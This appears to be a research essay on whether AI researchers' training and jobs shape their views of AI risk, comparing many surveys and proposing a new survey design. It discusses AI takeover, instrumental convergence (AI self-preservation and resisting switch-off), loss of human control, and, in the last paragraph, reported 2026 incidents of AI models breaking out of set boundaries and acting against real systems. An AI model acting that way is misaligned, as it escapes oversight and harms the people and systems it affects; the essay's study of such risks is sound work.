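Surveys show that effective altruists change their priorities after joining. In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they had once put a different cause first, and 54% of those who had switched had moved towards reducing catastrophic risks or improving the long-term future. At least some concern about AI therefore probably developed after people joined. But disagreement about causes was also the second most common reason people gave that year for losing interest in effective altruism, so someone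 who joined to fight malaria and disliked the focus on AI may have left before the next survey.

None of these surveys could fully test the belief claim, even with a careful analysis of subjects, because they treated AI risk as a single cause. A lawyer who feared an AI-enabled dictatorship and a mathematician who feared a takeover by misaligned AI would both have chosen it. Respondents to the 2020 survey may have had political dangers in mind. When they wrote in causes missing from the list that they thought the movement should prioritize, safeguarding democracy against authoritarianism was one of the two most common.

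### A survey that could answer the question

A better survey would put the same four questions to everyone in the field:

1. What is the probability that each of the following will cause the first irreversible AI catastrophe before 2100: misaligned takeover, people using AI to seize power, other misuse, war, or something else?
2. What fraction of each risk could you expect to remove if you spent your career on it?
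3. Which of these dangers should receive the next $100 million?
4. What did you study, what is your job, who employs you, and when did you enter the field?

Asking the first three questions separately would separate beliefs about risk from comparative advantage and views about funding. Asking only about the first catastrophe would avoid double counting, since a dictator might use AI to seize power and then lose control of the AI. Asking for the probability of each danger, not just its share of the total, would distinguish alignment researchers who think AI takeover is unusually likely from those who are more worried about everything.

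Respondents should write in their own numbers, and the organisers should vary the list at random. Half the sample could see misaligned takeover split into three kinds and the seizure of power as one item, and the other half could see the reverse. If splitting takeover raises its total by 15 percentage points among both technical and governance researchers, a five-point difference between them would look much less important. The difference would be more convincing if it stayed the same with either list.

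The survey could test whether training matters by comparing governance researchers who studied physics with those who studied politics. Comparing the physicists in governance with physicists in alignment could help show whether the job matters. That comparison would still mix the influence of the job with people's reasons for choosing it, so the survey should record year of entry.

A useful survey would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If answers vary as much as they seem to have in 2020, detecting a five-point difference between two groups with 80% probability would take about 140 people in each group, or about 420 for three groups. Bensinger got replies from about 38% of the people he contacted. At that rate, contacting everyone in the field, which Stephen McAleese estimated at 1,100 people in 2025, would bring in about 418 replies. That would be just enough if the three groups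 were equally large, which they almost certainly aren't. Colleagues also influence one another, so 20 people from one office provide less information than 20 from different offices. The organisers would therefore do better to compare alignment and governance staff within the same organisations where possible, and to pay them enough to get well over half to reply.

Researchers who survey the field should send the survey through employers, because people who answer posts on LessWrong or attend a particular summit may share opinions that have nothing to do with their jobs. They should announce in advance which groups they will compare, so that nobody can suspect them of choosing the comparison after seeing the results. They should also publish the answers by training and role, and put the same questions to the same people every year, including those who have left the field. If someone moves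 from alignment to governance in 2028, her answers from 2027 will show whether she already thought power concentration was the greater danger.

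## Do people with other training, or the same training, see different risks?

If a computing degree alone made people fear a takeover by misaligned AI, AI researchers outside the safety field would fear it too, and people trained in law, diplomacy or war would not. Several surveys have covered these groups, but few used the same question.

### Computer scientists outside the field

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team tried automated methods to sort the 3,718 answers but found that sorting by hand captured more, and one person did most of the hand sorting. The category percentages add up to about 137%, so some answers went into more than one category.

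Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers and the alignment or control of advanced AI in 4.0%, about as often as power concentration (3.9%). The most common worry was malicious use, meaning deliberate harm (10.6%). The next was "misuse" (9.9%), which here included incorrect or inappropriate use, a broader meaning than is usual in AI safety. Misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) followed.

So a computing education doesn't usually make takeover the first risk someone thinks of. But answers to this question can't establish Karanam's conclusion that AI researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 10% chance may well write "misinformation". The same people could also have given the answers in a separate AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers, where roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a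 10% chance.

People in universities and companies named existential risk at about the same rate. If people in industry were playing down the danger to protect their jobs, we might expect a gap like the one between industry and academic toxicologists. But only about 126 people named existential risk, so a modest gap would be hard to detect.

Some older interviews came closer to testing what such researchers think of the takeover argument. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates spoke to 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 called the argument valid, and 30 of those had never heard of AI alignment.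 Seventeen said misuse worried them more than misalignment.

Of 16 people who worked in mathematics or theory, nine never accepted the argument, compared with three of 17 who worked on safety, privacy, robustness and similar topics. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an interest in mathematics made people believe in AI takeover. But the numbers are small, and the people who labelled the transcripts knew who had said what.

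Accepting the argument also had little to do with wanting to do alignment research. Fifty people gave a view on the argument and said whether they would do the research. About a third were interested or already doing it, both among those who accepted the argument and among those who didn't. Some of the others said they had different skills or priorities. The comparison is loose because Gates was less likely to ask about doing alignment research when people had rejected the argument, but it suggests that outsiders' beliefs, too, don't always match their choice of work.

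Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked safety researchers and other people with machine learning experience to rate the same statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major conference, and roughly 10% replied. In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

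| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

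The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people, most of whom had been on the same fellowship in Cambridge. Even so, the gap on the first statement is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, and it is between people who mostly share a technical background.

As the last row shows, academics and industry researchers nearly agreed with the safety researchers about whether an AI system would want to preserve itself, which is surprising because this sounds like the most speculative part of the takeover story. They disagreed much more about whether AGI was near and whether people could switch it off. Doubts about whether AGI is near would also lower estimates of political dangers, but the survey had no questions about those, though one respondent wrote that corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing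 risk than an evil AI.

### The 2012–13 survey

Technical people inside and outside the debate have seen AI risk differently since at least the start of the modern field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that is now useful mainly as history. The survey asked four groups to assume that AI would one day do most human jobs as well as a typical human, then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was an existential catastrophe.

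| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

The second group, who attended a conference about general AI, were the most worried, and gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. The philosophers and theorists came in between. Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups "theoretical" and the last two "technical", which makes theorists of AI look more worried than engineers. But they also say that the vast majority of the second group did technical work, whereas the philosophers and theorists mostly did not. Attending a conference about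 general AI seems to have mattered more than being technical.

Everyone had to assume that human-level AI would exist, so doubts about whether it was possible can't explain the gap. Disagreement about what would happen next may explain part of it. The median person in the second group gave a 90% chance that AI would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median among the most-cited authors was 50%.

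The response rates leave some doubt about these results. People who thought the questions silly were less likely to answer them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the others thought. They had also organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups. They questioned the second group about ten days after a meeting that included talks on the risks of general AI.

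### Missing arguments or missing people

One explanation for the gap is that outsiders don't know the arguments. Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. It is central to the case for takeover, because it implies that a system needs no hatred of humans to resist them. Among the 111 experts, only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The survey's abstract describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it, which is wrong.)

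People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that correlation comes from the safety researchers, who knew the term and were worried. Assume they scored two points higher on familiarity than everyone else, on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.3. Seven such people would produce a correlation of about −0.16 even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the rest.

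The survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, such as a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and no text had a clear effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only about 22 of the 87 respondents read each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

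Conversation may work better than reading. When Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. They were answering the project that had interviewed them, so they may have been polite. Still, their answers suggest that ignorance explains some of the gap. It explains less of the gap among committed sceptics, whose estimates hardly changed in the eight-week project run by Rosenberg and colleagues.

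The rival explanation is that people who find the field's arguments persuasive stay and the others leave. Gates's interviews give a rough idea of how strong this selection might be at the first step. Of the 97 interviewees, 55 (57%) called the argument valid, a generous count because it includes people who also called it invalid at another point. If all 97 had been considering a career in AI safety, one conversation could have put off more than two-fifths of them, whatever their training.

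These explanations can both be true, but an experiment could distinguish between them. Experimenters could pay randomly chosen machine learning researchers to study the arguments for and against AI takeover risk for a few weeks, and record their estimates of that risk before and after. The average estimate should move most of the way to the safety researchers' average if the participants had simply lacked the arguments, and stay close to where it began if the filter is responsible. Nearly everyone would need to stay to the end, because letting bored participants drop out would recreate the filter.

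The existing evidence does rule out the simplest form of the belief claim, that a computing degree is enough to make someone think takeover is the main danger, because thousands of people have the degree and don't think this. A more careful critic could say that training matters only in combination with another factor, such as a wish to work on the problem. Surveys of outsiders can't refute that, because outsiders lack that other factor.

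### A panel of many professions

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries answered the same questions in up to three rounds. The study used the Delphi method, so in the second and third rounds the experts saw one another's anonymous answers, with the reasons for them, and could revise their own. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included professors, government policymakers, risk managers from banks and other companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

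For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant something like more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risk, then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new measures | With pragmatic measures | Experts who said they knew about it |
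|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

The results for misalignment and power centralization were almost equal. The confidence interval for power centralization alone runs from 12% to 25%, so the order of the two is not meaningful. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or accidents, so it should not be read as takeover. Competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to deploy AI before it is safe, is more a cause of the other risks than a separate catastrophe.

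This panel's severity ratings can't be used to test whether people overrate the dangers they work on, because only specialists in each risk rated its severity. If every specialist overrated their own risk by five percentage points, every figure in the table would be five points too high, and there would be no outsiders' ratings to compare it with. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have been unusually worried about their own areas.

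A different question avoided this problem by letting every expert choose up to three top concerns from all 24 risks, whatever they specialised in. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), large-scale disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Misalignment was not in the top five. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts, so even the leading risks got only about twice that share.

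The two lists differ in places. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity. This could mean that outsiders worry about it more than specialists do, or that people's concerns include things the severity scale left out.

The paper reports no breakdown by training or speciality. Saeri and colleagues' data are public, and if they link each person's top concerns to their areas of knowledge, anyone could compare the 125 people who said they knew about misalignment with the 147 who didn't. Those groups are probably large enough to detect a gap of 14 percentage points or more in how often they chose misalignment. A similar comparison for power centralization would show whether specialists in political dangers also tend to choose the risk they know about.

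The result would need careful interpretation, because the average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks. An expert who claimed knowledge of misalignment, governance failure and privacy could be an engineer or a lawyer. The panel also overlaps with the AI safety field. Stephen Casper, who accuses the field of neglecting institutions, co-wrote the paper, and many of its authors also served as experts. The panel is better described as a group in which alignment researchers are outnumbered than as a group of outsiders.

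The second scenario is relevant to how people divide their work between risks. The experts estimated that pragmatic measures would remove about half of the misalignment risk and about two-fifths of the power centralization risk. A difference that small wouldn't justify putting nearly everyone on alignment. But these estimates are little help in choosing a research career, since the measures could include laws as well as technical fixes, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

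### National security officials and forecasters

If people overrate dangers that suit their skills, we would expect national security officials to worry about adversaries. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. When asked to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Disinformation came second with 51%, and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third with 39%.

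This fits the law of the instrument, but the wording of the question also made this answer more likely. Someone asked about threats to national security will naturally think of hostile states, but might put AI takeover first if asked about threats to humanity.

Their answers to another question fit the law much less well. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Leaders of existential risk organisations gave a lower figure, 25%, for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Careers in defence and diplomacy had evidently not led these respondents to dismiss loss of control.

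However, the respondents don't seem to have meant takeover by loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes a scenario with no way to regain control. (It also misreports the median estimate of 33% as 33% of respondents.) Yet when the survey asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people, only 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance by 2050. The median respondent must therefore have thought that AI could escape human control without killing that many people. A survey that asked only about loss of control would have made the respondents look more alarmed than most alignment researchers.

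They also disagreed widely with one another. The middle half of their answers on loss of control ranged from 15% to 75%, so even if working in this field influences people's views, it doesn't bring them close to agreement.

About 93% of the participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and more than half named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found them through professional networks and recommendations from other participants, and note that this may have favoured people who already thought AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and made the 2015 safety grants, supported the project. A random sample of military officers and diplomats might be much less worried about AI.

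Superforecasters are a useful contrast because others chose them for their forecasting accuracy rather than their field. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they and specialists estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for an estimate of roughly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. They also report that, in long-range forecasting generally, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' later project, most of them superforecasters, fit the same pattern.

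If specialists in many dangers are more worried than superforecasters, we don't need an explanation specific to mathematicians for the high estimates in AI safety. People who spend their careers on a possible disaster may be inclined to think it likely, or they may know more about it. Nuclear engineers and toxicologists were less worried than the public, but most of them had chosen to work with a technology rather than on a danger. Superforecasters' judgments also have limits here, because they earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years.

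### Lining up the numbers

It is tempting to put all these groups in order from most to least worried. The table shows why that would be a mistake.

| Group | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security survey, 2026 | AI outside human control | Ten years | Median 33% |
| National security survey, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10 million | By 2050 | Median below 5% |
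| Delphi panel, 2025 | Misalignment causing over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | Five years | Mean about 17% |
| Leaders of existential risk organisations, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Median 25% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Extinction from AI | This century | Roughly 3% |
| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | Existential catastrophe, if human-level AI exists | Long run | Mean 8% |

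The outcomes differ in severity by several orders of magnitude. The Delphi panel would count a software failure that cost $100 billion as a catastrophe, but nobody would call it a takeover. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, around 800 million deaths, and got probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Those figures are far below 17%, but the two groups could agree completely about what will happen because they were estimating different outcomes.

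Estimates over different time spans can't easily be converted to the same span. If the risk stayed the same in every five-year period, 17% by 2030 would become 94% by 2100. Few panelists are likely to believe that misaligned AI has a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, even a $100 billion one. They may expect the danger to pass as people learn to handle it, or they may have given the same number for the next five years that they would have given for the next fifty.

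The Delphi figure is also hard to compare with the national security figures because it is a mean and they are medians. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the mean was about three times the median.

Survey dates matter more each year. Many of the academics who told Field that AGI was too far away to worry about might not say so now. The national security survey closed on 15 July 2026. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which AI models had broken out of the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, was sure these incidents would have influenced the results. If alignment researchers had been surveyed that August and their answers compared with the officials' answers from May, any difference would have reflected the effect of the news as well as any effect of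 training.
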